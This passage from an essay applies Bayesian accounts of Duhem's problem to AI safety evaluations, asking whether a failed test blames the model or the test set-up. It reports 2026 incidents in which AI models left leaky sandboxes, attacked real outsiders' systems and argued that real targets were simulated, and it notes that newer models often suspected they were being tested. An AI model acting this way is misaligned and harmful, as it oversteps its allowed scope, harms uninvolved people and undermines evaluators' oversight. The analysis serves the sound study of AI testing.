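| The weight of chlorine | 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.78 and 0.13 | 0.88 and 0.07 |
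| Holt's test of quantum theory | 0.45 and 0.8 | 0.14 and 0.69 | 0.14 and 0.69 |
| The Einstein–de Haas experiment | 0.5 and 0.999 | 0.001 and 0.998 | 0.91 and 0.09 |
| The sandbox (S in place of T) | 0.9 and 0.8 | 0.64 and 0.29 | 0.56 and 0.13 |

The first two cases are identical until the second step. In the moon's case, the probability of Newtonian theory fell by about 12 percentage points because the conjunction failed, then regained most of that loss because the rivals could not explain what astronomers saw.

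Dorling's figures make Holt's result certain in all three surviving combinations, so the second step changes nothing and the partial posterior equals the full posterior.

The Einstein–de Haas experiment is the opposite extreme. Physicists were so sure that no unknown cause was at work that, on the illustrative figures used earlier (r and s at 1 in 10,000), the refutation alone would have almost destroyed the theory of circulating currents. Taking the measured value into account reverses that conclusion, so anyone who had stopped at the refutation would have rejected a theory that the experiment supported.

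### When the second step makes no difference

The table also shows how the details can matter. Three combinations survive a refutation, and E can be unusually probable or improbable in any of them:

- Only T is true. The Einstein–de Haas value was far more probable here than anywhere else.
- Only A is true. The moon's acceleration was very improbable here.
- Neither is true. In the sandbox example an attack on a real system is most probable here, because an unsafe agent has found an open door.

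If none of these holds, the partial and full posteriors are equal. The two posteriors for T can also be equal by coincidence, when the last two effects cancel.

Strevens limited his account to cases in which E affects T and A only, or almost only, by refuting their conjunction. He counted the discovery of Neptune among them, arguing that irregularities in Uranus's orbit bore on Newton's theory by showing that it made wrong predictions when combined with the accepted picture of the solar system. He also thought Newstein effects are rare when the auxiliary concerns experimental conditions.

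The reason to expect this is much the same as Dorling's reason for setting s equal to 1 in the lunar case. An impure sample or a drifting instrument could produce almost any reading, so the reading is little evidence for or against the theory. But this reasoning applies only to the combinations in which A is false. It doesn't establish how well the rivals predict E when the conditions were sound, which was the figure that mattered in the lunar case. The auxiliary there did concern the conditions of observation, since astronomers were using the turning earth as their clock, yet the details of E lowered the auxiliary's probability from 0.13 to 0.003.

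The reason can also fail when A is false, if the likely faults are lopsided. Dorling describes such a case from 1919, when astronomers photographed stars near the eclipsed sun to see whether its gravity bent their light as Einstein had predicted. In his account, two telescopes at Sobral in Brazil produced usable results. One telescope's results agreed with Einstein's prediction, and those from the other, slightly larger telescope agreed with Newton's. This conflict showed that the auxiliary assumption, that both telescopes had worked properly, was false.

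If that had been all the astronomers knew, the odds between Einstein and Newton would have stayed the same. But they also knew which telescope had given which result. The larger mirror was more likely to have distorted in the heat, and the distortion would have moved the star images from the positions Einstein predicted to those Newton predicted, or beyond them. The astronomers could hardly think of a fault that would have moved the images in the smaller telescope the other way. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the pair of results had a probability of 1 in 10 if Einstein was right and a telescope had failed, and 1 in 1,000 if Newton was right and a telescope had failed. The results would multiply the odds on Einstein against Newton by 100.

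Dorling thinks the astronomers' conclusion was correct. He reports that they had no direct evidence at the time that the larger mirror had distorted, and that nobody looked for the opposite distortion in the smaller one. Some years later, a re-examination of the photographic plates reportedly found signs of the distortion. Until then, the astronomers had based their conclusion on which faults they could imagine.

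In another of his examples, general relativity implies that Mercury's orbit shifts by 42 to 43 seconds of arc per century more than the other planets can explain, and astronomers reported that figure. The rival Brans–Dicke theory of gravity implied a value about 5 seconds different. Robert Dicke argued that the exact agreement with general relativity slightly favoured his own theory, because the reported figure depended on many other astronomical quantities and astronomers had always had to revise such figures. He also knew of neglected disturbances that would probably move this one towards his prediction.

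Here T is the Brans–Dicke theory, and A is the assumption that the figure was as accurate as astronomers claimed. Suppose Dicke gave A a prior of only 0.1. Suppose also that an inaccurate figure had a 0.3 chance of matching general relativity if his theory was true, and a 0.1 chance if general relativity was true. Learning only that T and A are not both true multiplies the odds on his theory by 0.9. The full calculation multiplies them by 0.3 × 0.9 / (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.1), or about 1.4, so the theory becomes more probable.

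Dorling thinks Dicke's reasoning was valid, although physicists later abandoned Dicke's theory because of laser measurements of the moon's distance. The argument works only for someone who already thinks A is more likely false than true. With a prior of 0.5 for A and the same likelihoods, the odds on Dicke's theory would fall to less than a third of their earlier value.

### Fitelson and Waterman's objection

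Fitelson and Waterman show in their Theorem 1 that if E affects T and A only by refuting their conjunction, the priors alone determine which of the two hypotheses is disconfirmed more.

The proof is short. Once T and A cannot both be true, the probability left to T is the part in which T is true without A, and the probability left to A is the part in which A is true without T. Before the refutation each hypothesis also had the part in which both are true. They lose the same amount of prior probability, so the hypothesis that was ahead stays ahead. Rescaling the surviving probabilities so that they add up to 1 does not change the order. In symbols,

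Q(T) − Q(A) = [P(T) − P(A)] / [1 − P(T true, A true)]

A similar calculation shows that the hypothesis with the higher prior also loses less probability. Both results hold whether or not T and A are independent.

This is a strong consequence, because Dorling had concluded that the most probable member of a refuted conjunction need not lose the least probability. In his example, with priors of 0.6 for T and 0.9 for A, the auxiliary took nearly all the blame, whereas the refutation alone would put most of it on the theory. If only the partial posterior counted, the evidence could never put most of the blame on the more probable member, as it did in Dorling's example.

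A lottery with eleven equally likely tickets shows what the partial posterior leaves out. Let T be the proposition that the winning ticket is numbered 1 to 6, and A the proposition that it is numbered 5 to 9. T has a prior of 6/11 and A has 5/11. Both are true if the winner is 5 or 6, and both are false if it is 10 or 11.

An official now announces that the winner is neither 5 nor 6. This refutes the conjunction and gives no other information. Nine tickets remain. Only T is true on four of them and only A on three, so the posteriors are 4/9 for T and 3/9 for A. T was slightly more probable than A before the announcement and is still more probable, as Theorem 1 requires.

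Suppose the official had said instead that the winner is 4, 7, 8 or 9. This also refutes the conjunction, because it rules out 5 and 6. But T now has one of the four remaining tickets and A has three, so T falls from 0.55 to 0.25 and A rises from 0.45 to 0.75. If the official had named 1, 2, 3 and 7, T would have ended at 0.75 and A at 0.25. The priors and the refuted conjunction are the same in all three cases, so the priors cannot explain why the final probabilities differ.

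Strevens had excluded cases in which E carries such information, so the lottery is not evidence that he made a mistake, but it does show how much his restriction excludes. His method is useful for real failures only if many of them at least approximately resemble the first announcement.

### How close is close enough?

In practice E always carries some information beyond the refutation. Strevens therefore also had to argue that if the extra information is slight, the partial posterior is close to the full one. Fitelson and Waterman challenged this step with their Theorem 2. Strevens replied in 2005 with a proof that the step is sound, and Fitelson and Waterman withdrew the theorem in 2007.

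A version of the proof takes only a few lines. Let k compare the probability of E when only T is true with its average probability over all the surviving combinations:

k = P(E given T true, A false) / P(E given that T and A are not both true)

By Bayes' rule, the second step of the calculation multiplies the partial posterior by k:

P(T given E) = k × Q(T)

Subtracting Q(T) from both sides and ignoring the sign gives

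|P(T given E) − Q(T)| = |k − 1| × Q(T)

The vertical bars mean absolute value. Since Q(T) is at most 1, the gap between the two posteriors cannot exceed |k − 1|. If k is between 0.99 and 1.01, using the partial posterior misstates the probability of T by no more than one percentage point.

The condition must use the absolute value of k − 1. If it required only that k − 1 be less than 0.01, k could be 0. In that case E cannot happen if T is true, so E refutes T, however high T's partial posterior. In the lottery, the announcement of 4, 7, 8 or 9 gives a k of 0.56, and the gap between 0.44 and 0.25 is 0.44 × 4/9, or 0.19.

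Because k is a ratio, E can also matter when its likelihoods differ very little in absolute terms. Suppose that E has a probability of one in a million if only T is true and an average of one in ten thousand over the survivors. The difference is less than a hundredth of a percentage point, but k is 0.01, so E cuts the probability that T had after the refutation by 99 per cent. Sufficiently detailed evidence is very improbable on every hypothesis, so small differences between likelihoods are no reason to ignore the details.

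Fitelson and Waterman replaced their withdrawn theorem with Theorem 3*, which concerns the likelihood-ratio measure of support, the factor by which E multiplies the odds on T. Even if the partial and full posteriors are close as probabilities, they can be far apart on this measure, and the comparison between T and A can be reversed.

For example, suppose T and A are independent, with priors of 0.01 and 0.02. The refutation alone multiplies the prior odds on T by 0.98 and those on A by 0.99, so T does slightly worse. Suppose also that E is half as probable when only A is true as it is in the other surviving combinations. The full calculation then multiplies the prior odds on T by 0.99 and those on A by 0.495. A now does far worse than T, although each posterior is within one percentage point of its value after the refutation alone.

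Few investigators would rely on an auxiliary they thought 98 per cent likely to be false, but the same thing happens when a prior is close to 1, as a developer's prior for a safety claim may be. Suppose S has a prior of 0.999 and A a prior of 0.5. The refutation alone lowers S to 0.998. If the rest of E is ten times as probable when S is false as when it is true, S ends at 0.98. That further drop is less than two percentage points, but it raises the probability that the system is unsafe from 0.2 per cent to 2 per cent, which is a serious difference for a system that operates in many places.

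The two theorems are compatible. Strevens was right that a nearly uninformative E gives nearly the partial posterior, which is enough to tell how probable T now is, but Fitelson and Waterman were right that it does not show which hypothesis the evidence counts against more strongly. Duhem's problem is usually posed as a question about blame, so that comparison is hard to avoid. *The Quine-Duhem Thesis* evaluates both Bayesian models and prefers Dorling's. That preference seems right for deciding what to believe after a failure, because Dorling's formula includes the partial posterior as a special case and an investigator who uses it must say when that case applies. Strevens's formula is the better guide to how much of the damage came from the refutation itself.

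### The record of an AI failure

In the examples from physics and chemistry, E was often a single number. When an AI agent leaves its sandbox, E may be a log of thousands of commands, the messages the agent sent, and whatever it wrote about its plans. The argument that the extra information is negligible is much weaker for the AI case.

One reason is that a safety claim is about conduct, which the log records, whereas Prout's hypothesis is about atoms and implies little about what a faulty balance will show. Even in a leaky sandbox, an agent that keeps to its scope should behave differently from one that does not. It is more likely, for instance, to check its instructions, or to stop when it finds signs that a server belongs to someone outside the exercise. The evidence therefore remains informative about S despite a fault in the set-up, unlike a reading from a drifting instrument, which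 is uninformative about T.

The sandbox example shows the size of the effect. The refutation alone lowers the probability of the safety claim from 0.9 to 0.64, and learning that the agent attacked a real system lowers it further, to 0.56. Two versions of the example each add one detail from the log. In one, the agent looked up the server's owner, found the name of a real company, and carried on. In the other, it came across real customer records, stopped at once and reported what it had done. The table gives invented probabilities for each detail, assuming that the attack has happened.

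| Detail in the log | Safe agent, leaky sandbox | Unsafe agent, sound sandbox | Unsafe agent, leaky sandbox | Posterior of S | Posterior of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the attack itself | – | – | – | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| Found the owner and carried on | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.07 | 0.37 |
| Found real records, stopped and reported | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.94 | 0.02 |

Both logs refute the same conjunction, and the priors are the same, but one log leaves the safety claim with a probability of 0.07 while the other raises it above its prior. A safe agent might continue after finding the owner's name if it thought the name was part of the scenario, so the first likelihood in that row is 0.02 rather than 0. But such agents would be rare, and relying on the partial posterior of 0.64 would badly mislead a developer.

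The value of k is about 0.1 for the log in which the agent carried on and about 1.5 for the log in which it stopped. Strevens's proof guarantees the accuracy of the partial posterior only when k is close to 1. The guarantee does not apply in this example, and there is no general reason to expect it to apply to a detailed record of conduct.

A detailed log also makes it easy to count the same evidence twice. Suppose a log contains ten suspicious commands, each twice as probable from an unsafe agent as from a safe one. If the commands were independent, together they would be 1,024 times as probable from an unsafe agent. But all ten may follow from one decision, such as treating a particular server as a target. Once the first command has revealed that decision, the other nine add little, and the correct factor may be close to 2. The analysis therefore has to use the probability of the whole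 sequence given each combination of S and A.

Reassuring details need the same care, since an unsafe agent may produce them too. Dorling gives a parallel from research on extrasensory perception, in which a subject at one of the best-controlled laboratories guesses a thousand cards in a row correctly. Defenders of extrasensory perception regard it as delicate and ideal conditions as very rare, so even they should not expect a perfect score. Cheating could easily produce one. The result would therefore count against their claims, even though those claims predict it under ideal conditions.

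Likewise, an agent that stops and reports itself may be safe, or it may have noticed that someone was monitoring the test. If unsafe agents would stop and report in 40 per cent of such cases instead of 5 per cent, the probability of the safety claim given the same log is 0.66 instead of 0.94. That is lower than its prior and only slightly higher than its partial posterior, so stopping and reporting is then weak evidence of safety, even if it looks good in an incident report.

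These likelihoods are hard to judge fairly after the event, because a developer who has read the log can always find a reason why a safe agent might have acted this way, and a critic can find a reason why an unsafe one would. Evaluators can reduce the problem by writing down before the test what conduct they would expect in each of the three surviving combinations. They can calculate the partial posterior at the same time, because it depends only on the priors. If their later probability for the safety claim is far from that figure, they should be able to point to the details in the log that justify the difference.

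## Which priors let a developer keep a safety claim?

The probability of a safety claim after a failed test depends on the prior of the claim, the prior of the auxiliary, and the ratios r and s, which compare how well safe and unsafe systems account for the failure. The factor by which the odds on the claim fall depends only on the last three, and not on the prior of the claim, which a developer will probably think of first.

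### The general formula

Write a for P(A), the prior probability that the set-up was sound, so that o(A) is a/(1 − a). With S in place of T, and with S and A independent as before, Dorling's longer formula becomes

o′(S) = o(S) × (1 − a) / (a × r + (1 − a) × s)

Both ratios have the same denominator, the probability that a safe system produces the failure in a faulty set-up. Call this probability u.

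A limited search found no published work that uses such a formula to divide blame between an AI safety claim and the test behind it, and the numbers here are illustrative. The need for some such numbers is less controversial. *Duhem's problem revisited* (Dietrich and Honenberger, 2018) surveyed philosophers' answers to the problem and concluded that all of them depend on information beyond the logic of the failed test.

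*A Bayesian epistemology for LLM evaluation* is the closest published work. It recommends that evaluators of language models state their priors and likelihoods and average over auxiliary factors, such as a model's sensitivity to prompt format. The denominator of the formula above is such an average. However, the paper's hypotheses are about what a model can do, while a safety claim is about what it will refrain from doing.

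Rushing (2024), in *AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias*, also uses probabilities to analyse behavioural tests. He criticises the rule that behaviour is evidence of an ability such as deception only if there is a theoretical reason to expect that ability. He argues that the rule, once made precise, absurdly implies that failing a behavioural task supports the presence of the theoretical feature. If he is right, a developer cannot use that rule to dismiss a bad result without calculating the probabilities.

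### Four outcomes from the same priors

Suppose a developer gives the safety claim a prior of 0.95 and the auxiliary a prior of 0.9. The table shows how a failure changes both probabilities under four assumptions about the ratios.

| r | s | Odds on S multiplied by | Posterior of S | Posterior of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.01 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.36 | 0.87 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.66 | 0.31 |
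| 5 | 5 | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.65 |

When r is 0.02, Dorling's figure for the moon, an unsafe system in a sound set-up is a fiftieth as likely to fail in this way as a safe system in a faulty one. The developer can then blame the test and lose almost no confidence in the system. When r and s are both 5, an unsafe system is five times as likely to fail in this way as a safe system in a faulty set-up, whether or not the unsafe system's set-up is sound. The safety claim is then probably false and the test was probably sound.

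Now suppose that the developer wants to know when the claim stays at 0.9 or above, which means odds of at least 9. The prior odds are 19, so rearranging the formula gives

r ≤ (19/9 − s) × (1 − a) / a

| Prior of A | Largest r if s = 1 | Largest r if s = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.11 |
| 0.9 | 0.12 | 0.012 |
| 0.99 | 0.011 | 0.0011 |

If s is above about 2.1, no value of r is small enough, because the failure would lower the claim's probability below 0.9 even if the developer had known that the set-up was faulty. In the sandbox example, s was 5.

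If r and s are both 1, the claim keeps a probability of at least 0.9 only if the prior of A is at most about 0.53. Before running the test, the developer would have had to think it was about as likely to be unsound as sound. Dorling remarks that scientists rarely rely on an auxiliary they think is probably false, and do so mainly when they cannot calculate anything otherwise. A developer who held such a low prior can keep the safety claim, but has to admit that the test could never have provided much evidence about it.

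### Confidence in the system

A higher prior helps, since the posterior odds are the prior odds multiplied by a fixed factor, but if that factor is small, the prior has to be very high. With a at 0.9 and both ratios at 5, the failure divides the odds on S by 50. A prior of 0.99 then falls to 0.66, and the prior would have to be about 0.998 to leave the claim at 0.9.

High confidence in the system helps even less when the developer is equally confident in the test. If both priors are 0.99 and both ratios are 1, the posteriors of S and A are both almost exactly one half.

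The source of the prior matters too, as it did for Prout's hypothesis. A developer who is 99 per cent sure that a system is safe because it passed many earlier tests in the same environment must lower that prior if they call the environment misleading.

### Confidence in the test

With r and s both at 1, the failure multiplies the odds on S by 1 − a, the prior probability that the test was faulty. Raising a from 0.9 to 0.99 therefore makes the odds after the failure ten times lower. A safety claim with a prior probability of 0.95 falls to 0.16 instead of 0.66.

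A developer who cites a test's reliability when the results are good has claimed a high value of a, and should use the same value when a result is bad. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic argued in its risk assessment of its model Mythos Preview that its tests would probably have caught the model if it were coherently misaligned, that is, if it consistently pursued aims that Anthropic did not intend. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, agreed with the conclusion, largely on priors, but thought much of the evidence for the tests' reliability was weak.

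A test can be good at catching misconduct and still produce false alarms, so a developer can sometimes trust its clean results and doubt its bad ones. This is inconsistent when both kinds of result are credible for the same reason. If a developer says a clean result is credible because the scenario was realistic and the instructions were clear, those features also make a bad result hard to dismiss.

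A developer can have legitimate reasons to choose a lower value of a. *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning* (2024) argues that every estimate of a model's error rests on assumptions that nobody can fully test, because the conditions in which they hold may change. Such assumptions should never get a prior of 1. Reviewers can also look for specific weaknesses before a failure. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, two people each searched part of the argument for reasons it might fail, then criticised each other's findings. One objection was that a model with no awareness of its own situation could still do severe harm, because someone might supply the relevant information in its prompt.

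But additional doubts protect the safety claim only if they would explain this particular failure. Suppose the chance of a leaky sandbox is 0.1, and a safe agent attacks a real server in a tenth of leaky sandboxes. The probability of the failure if S is true is then 0.01. The developer adds a 0.1 chance that someone recorded the model's version number incorrectly. The chance that at least one assumption is false rises to 0.19, but a wrong version number would not make a safe agent attack anything, so the probability of the failure is still 0.01 and the posterior of S does not change. In the formula, the lower value of a helps the developer, but u falls by nearly half, which raises r and cancels the benefit.

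### Rivals that predict the failure

Newton's theory kept its probability because few of its rivals could have explained the moon's acceleration. But the hypothesis that an AI system puts success at its task above the limits set for it is a rival to the safety claim that may explain a great deal. Such a system will attack an unauthorised server if that looks like the way to finish an exercise. It will do so even in a sound sandbox if it can, and it has no reason to stop when it learns that the server belongs to someone else.

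Let w be the share of the probability of "S is false" that belongs to this rival. If the system is unsafe, in other words, w is the chance that it is unsafe in this way. The other rivals can only add to r, so

r ≥ w × P(E given this rival, A true) / u

Suppose a system of this kind would produce the failure half the time in a sound set-up, and a safe system would produce it a tenth of the time in a faulty one. Then r is at least 5w. To keep r below the limit of 0.12, the developer must think w is below about 2.5 per cent.

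That is close to the 2 per cent Dorling assigned to the troublesome rivals of Newton's theory, but he could give physical reasons for his figure. A developer would need comparable reasons for thinking that an unsafe system would almost certainly be unsafe in some other way. Such reasons are not easy to find, because developers train agents to complete tasks.

This rival explains some failures less well. Suppose an agent deletes files unrelated to its task and gains nothing by it. An agent bent on finishing the task would have no reason to do that, and a mislabelled folder might explain it better, so r could be small. The developer has to estimate r separately for each kind of failure.

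### Evidence about r

Experiments can help with the estimate, as an incident from 2026 shows. In July, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, was testing Anthropic's model Mythos 5 on a hacking exercise. The model tried to insert malicious code into the project of a real software maintainer who was not involved in the exercise. In its reasoning, it described the people it was attacking as simulated.

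In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident with a simulated internet. An agent on a long task works from a summary of its earlier steps. The researchers made nine versions of this summary with up to 16 added clarifications, for example that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the evaluation, and had the model continue from each version 25 times. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run that included all 16 clarifications. In separate runs, the researchers asked the model direct questions. After about four clarifications, it was more likely than not to answer that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person.

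These replays bear on the ratio of r to s. Since u cancels,

r/s = P(E given S false, A true) / P(E given S false, A false)

The ratio r/s compares how an unsafe system behaves in a sound set-up with how it behaves in a faulty one. Let A be the assumption that the model had correct information about the maintainer, and suppose that Mythos 5 is a typical unsafe system. Correcting the information made no visible difference to how often Mythos 5 attacked, so r/s is close to 1. In every case in the table of outcomes, s is at least 1, so r is far above the limit of 0.12.

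The answer is different for another auxiliary. When the team also added a section to the summary that told the model not to attack, Mythos 5 continued in only 3 of 25 runs. If A is the assumption that the agent had an explicit prohibition, r/s is about 0.12. This equals the limit when s is 1, but 25 runs are too few to show which side of the limit the true value is on, because 3 attacks in 25 are compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 3 and 31 per cent. The replays also began when the model was about to submit the malicious code, so they measure how readily it continues an attack rather than starts one.

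To learn r itself, the developer also needs u, the rate at which safe systems make the same mistake in a faulty set-up. This rate is harder to estimate because researchers must first find a system they have good reason to call safe. Opus 5.5, a later Anthropic model, did not attack in any of its 225 replays. If it is safe, u may be small and both ratios large. But only 25 of those replays came without clarifications, and a model with a true attack rate of 11 per cent would not attack in 25 runs about one time in twenty. The team had also removed misleading words such as "persona" from the summary in all the replays, so none fully reproduced the original fault.

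Järviniemi and colleagues then tested eight models from Anthropic and OpenAI on 100 simulated hacking challenges. Each challenge specified an in-scope target, and the researchers counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider instead.

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason the model gave for stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
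| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Scope or harm |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Scope or harm |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Scope or harm |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Scope or harm |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Scope or harm |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The models' reasons for not attempting a delivery matter as much as their attempt rates. GPT-5.5 never attempted one, but it mostly stopped because the attack looked impractical, and it might behave differently where an attack is easier. Its rate of zero is a poor estimate of how a safe system behaves. Opus 5.5 mostly cited scope or harm, so its rate is a better candidate for that estimate. However, the newer Anthropic models were much more likely than Mythos 5 to suspect they were in an alignment test, so the researchers could not tell how much of the improvement was real.

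Some of the higher rates are also uncertain. In 89 per cent of GPT-6 Astra's runs, its output described the results of its commands as fabricated, and it might act differently on a real network. Opus 4.8 ran out of context, the amount of text a model can take in at once, in 153 of 200 runs, so its 8 per cent rate may be too low. The researchers also switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous hacking, so the rates are indirect evidence about the systems customers use.

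These rates can replace the invented figure of one half for how often a task-driven system would produce the failure, although none of them is r itself. If such a system behaves like Mythos 5 and u is 0.1, r is at least 6w, and the developer can assign the rival at most 2 per cent of the probability that S is false. If it behaves like Opus 4.8, the limit is 15 per cent. Six of the eight models in this evaluation attempted the attack at least once. The researchers think Mythos 5 was probably trying to complete the task, although they had no access to details of its training and describe their evidence as indirect. A developer would therefore find it hard to defend an r of 0.02 for a failure like this one.

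The model's stated reasons are evidence about u. A safe system that had been misled would probably weigh the clues fairly and sometimes lean towards caution. The team listed 15 kinds of bad argument in the models' answers about whether the maintainer was real, and all favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred this from a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the maintainer's project. Human programmers commonly keep such files, so the file was equally probable on both hypotheses and was evidence for neither. Errors that all favour continuing the task are less probable from a safe system that was misled than from a system biased towards finishing.

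This inference depends on the model's own words. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), which criticises research on AI scheming, warns that a model's written reasoning may reflect only part of the process behind its actions. The replays are stronger evidence on this point because they measured what the model did. A similar method works for abilities. In an example from *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, a student fails a sum in their head but succeeds with pen and paper, which shows that the student can do arithmetic. Mythos 5 had the equivalent of pen and paper, and its conduct did not change.

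### Claims that allow some failures

So far we have assumed that S and A together make the failure impossible. Many evaluations do not support such a strong claim. *Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Longjohn, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes how evaluators often give a model a fixed set of prompts and mark each output as harmful or not. The natural claim is then that harmful outputs are rare.

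If S allows a small rate of failure, the formula needs one more ratio:

t = P(E given S true, A true) / P(E given S true, A false)

The term a × t joins the numerator:

o′(S) = o(S) × (a × t + 1 − a) / (a × r + (1 − a) × s)

The new term represents the possibility that a safe system in a sound set-up failed through bad luck. It usually makes little difference for a single run. Suppose S allows one failure in 10,000 runs and u is 0.1, so t is 0.001. With a at 0.9 and both ratios at 1, the posterior of S is still 0.66. Luck becomes a serious explanation only when the developer is so sure of the set-up that a fault in it is about as improbable as an unlucky run. With a at 0.999, the new term doubles the odds on S, but the posterior is still only about 0.04.

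With many runs, the number of failures matters. Mythos 5.1's rate of 0.3 per cent corresponds to one attempted delivery in 300 runs. Suppose someone had claimed that its rate was at most one in 10,000, the claim had a prior of 0.95, and the set-up was certainly sound. Even at the highest rate the claim allows, the probability of exactly one failure in 300 independent runs is about 0.03, compared with about 0.37 at a rate of one in 300. If one in 300 were the only alternative rate, the claim's posterior would be 0.60.

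This is nearly the worst case for the claim, because the alternative is the failure rate that best fits the data. A rate of one in ten would have produced about 30 failures, so seeing only one is strong evidence against it. The claim therefore loses less probability if the developer spreads the probability of "S is false" over many possible rates. The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent, but the 300 runs were three attempts at each of 100 scenarios.

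### Believing a claim and acting on it

The posterior of S does not by itself tell a developer whether to release a system. That also depends on what is at stake. Let B be the benefit of a release if S is true and L the loss if it is false, both measured against not releasing. A release has a positive expected value if

P(S) × B > (1 − P(S)) × L

which is the same as

P(S) > L / (L + B)

The threshold is 0.9 if the loss would be nine times the benefit, and 0.99 if it would be 99 times the benefit. Put more simply, the developer should release only if the odds on S exceed L/B, the ratio of loss to benefit.

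A small change in belief can therefore reverse a decision. With a at 0.9, s at 1 and r at 0.02, the failure lowers the odds on S from 19 to about 16, and its probability only from 0.95 to 0.94. If the loss would be 18 times the benefit, the developer should release the system before the failure but hold it back afterwards. The developer can consistently still believe the safety claim while declining to act on it. With r at 1, the odds fall much further, to 1.9, but a release is still worthwhile if the loss would be no greater than the benefit.

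The stakes should affect only the threshold, not the assessment of the evidence. *Lessons from a Chimp* objects to the proposal that researchers should accept any kind of data as evidence of scheming because scheming could be catastrophic. It argues that adjusting the assessment of evidence to its importance invites groupthink and confirmation bias. The formula for o′(S) supports this objection, since it contains neither L nor B. The objection is no reason to delay precautions, because even a small probability that the system is unsafe justifies them if L is large enough. Likewise, the size of B is no evidence that a developer's profitable product is safe.

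L must also include harm to people outside the company, such as the maintainer in the July incident, who had not agreed to take part in a test. A developer who counts only their own losses will set the threshold too low.

A developer can usually restrict a release rather than choose between full release and none, and a restricted release has its own threshold. Suppose that a full release would bring a benefit of 1 if S is true and a loss of 50 if S is false. The developer would then need a probability of about 0.98 that S is true to justify it. Restricting the system to a few supervised customers might halve the benefit and cut the loss to 5, which lowers the threshold to about 0.91. If a failed test reduced the developer's confidence in S from 0.95 to 0.94, the developer could justify the restricted release but not the full one, both before and after the test.

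## If the test set-up was faulty, is the model cleared?

The calculations so far apply when nobody knows whether the set-up was sound. But after several AI failures in 2026, investigators found a definite fault, such as an internet connection that should have been closed. In such cases, the developer knows that auxiliary assumption A was false. The failure can still count against the safety claim, because a safe system and an unsafe one may behave differently in the same faulty set-up.

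### What a known fault changes

If A is false, only two combinations remain: a safe system in a faulty set-up and an unsafe system in a faulty set-up. Suppose that the fault had nothing to do with the system's character, as when an engineer leaves a connection open. Learning about the fault then leaves the odds on S where they were, and only the system's conduct changes them:

o′(S) = o(S) / s

This is the general formula with the probability of A set to 0. The ratio r drops out because it applies only to sound set-ups. That leaves s, which compares how often unsafe and safe systems would produce the observed failure in a faulty set-up.

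A safety claim with a prior probability of 0.95 stays at 0.95 if s is 1, but falls to 0.86 if s is 3 and to 0.66 if s is 10. The fault therefore clears the model only if a safe model would have been as likely as an unsafe one to act the same way.

Finding the fault helps the developer, but it doesn't fully restore the safety claim. In the sandbox example, where s was 5, the attack lowered the probability of S from 0.9 to 0.56. If an engineer then finds an open connection, the probability rises to 0.64, because this rules out the possibility that an unsafe agent broke out of a sound sandbox.

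Finding a fault in the test set-up need not fully restore confidence in the safety claim. The harm often could not have happened without the fault, but the fault may explain how the model was able to cause harm without showing that the model is safe.

### Anthropic's explanation in July

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then searched 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests for similar events. On 30 July, it disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations. All three incidents happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text.

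Anthropic's prompt had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. A misconfiguration had left the connection open, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the outside firm that built the test environments, knew about it. Although the two companies established the fault themselves, there is little doubt that the connection was open, because one model uploaded a malicious package to a public software registry and 15 real systems installed it.

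Anthropic judged the incidents to be "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (A harness is the software that runs a model through a test.) The company argued that the prompt had led the models, "arguably reasonably", to mistake real systems for simulated ones. It also noted that the newest of the three models had stopped when it realised its target was real. Anthropic was in effect claiming that s was close to 1.

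A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) still blamed a failure of operational security, but also blamed the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. In September, Anthropic published a fuller assessment, withdrew its strong claims about what the models had believed, and reported a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed.

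During these weeks, Anthropic changed its view of the models' conduct and so, in effect, its estimate of s. Its view of the open connection stayed the same, and it still thought that isolating the tests would have prevented the incidents.

### How the models behaved

The table sets out what each model did when signs appeared that its targets were real.

| Model | Did it recognise that the systems were real? | What did it do next? |
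|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | Yes, but it assumed they were part of the exercise | Continued the attack in all four runs |
| Mythos 5 | Briefly, before it talked itself out of the idea | Continued until the session timed out |
| Internal research model | Late in the run, after deciding that the internet was a replica | Stopped the attack |
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | It considered at one point that its targets might be unrelated | Continued until its budget ran out |

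Anthropic learned of all four incidents by searching transcripts, months after the earliest of them.

Opus 4.7 had to find a piece of information about a fictional company, but came across a real company with nearly the same name and attacked it. The prompt did not specify which systems were in scope. To test whether this omission explained the attack, Anthropic's researchers replayed parts of the transcript with and without small changes. In the unmodified replays, the model acted against the real company about 69 per cent of the time. Adding a record that showed a long-established business made almost no difference. The rate fell to 23 per cent when the company's own system displayed a notice forbidding access, and to zero when the operator prohibited access.

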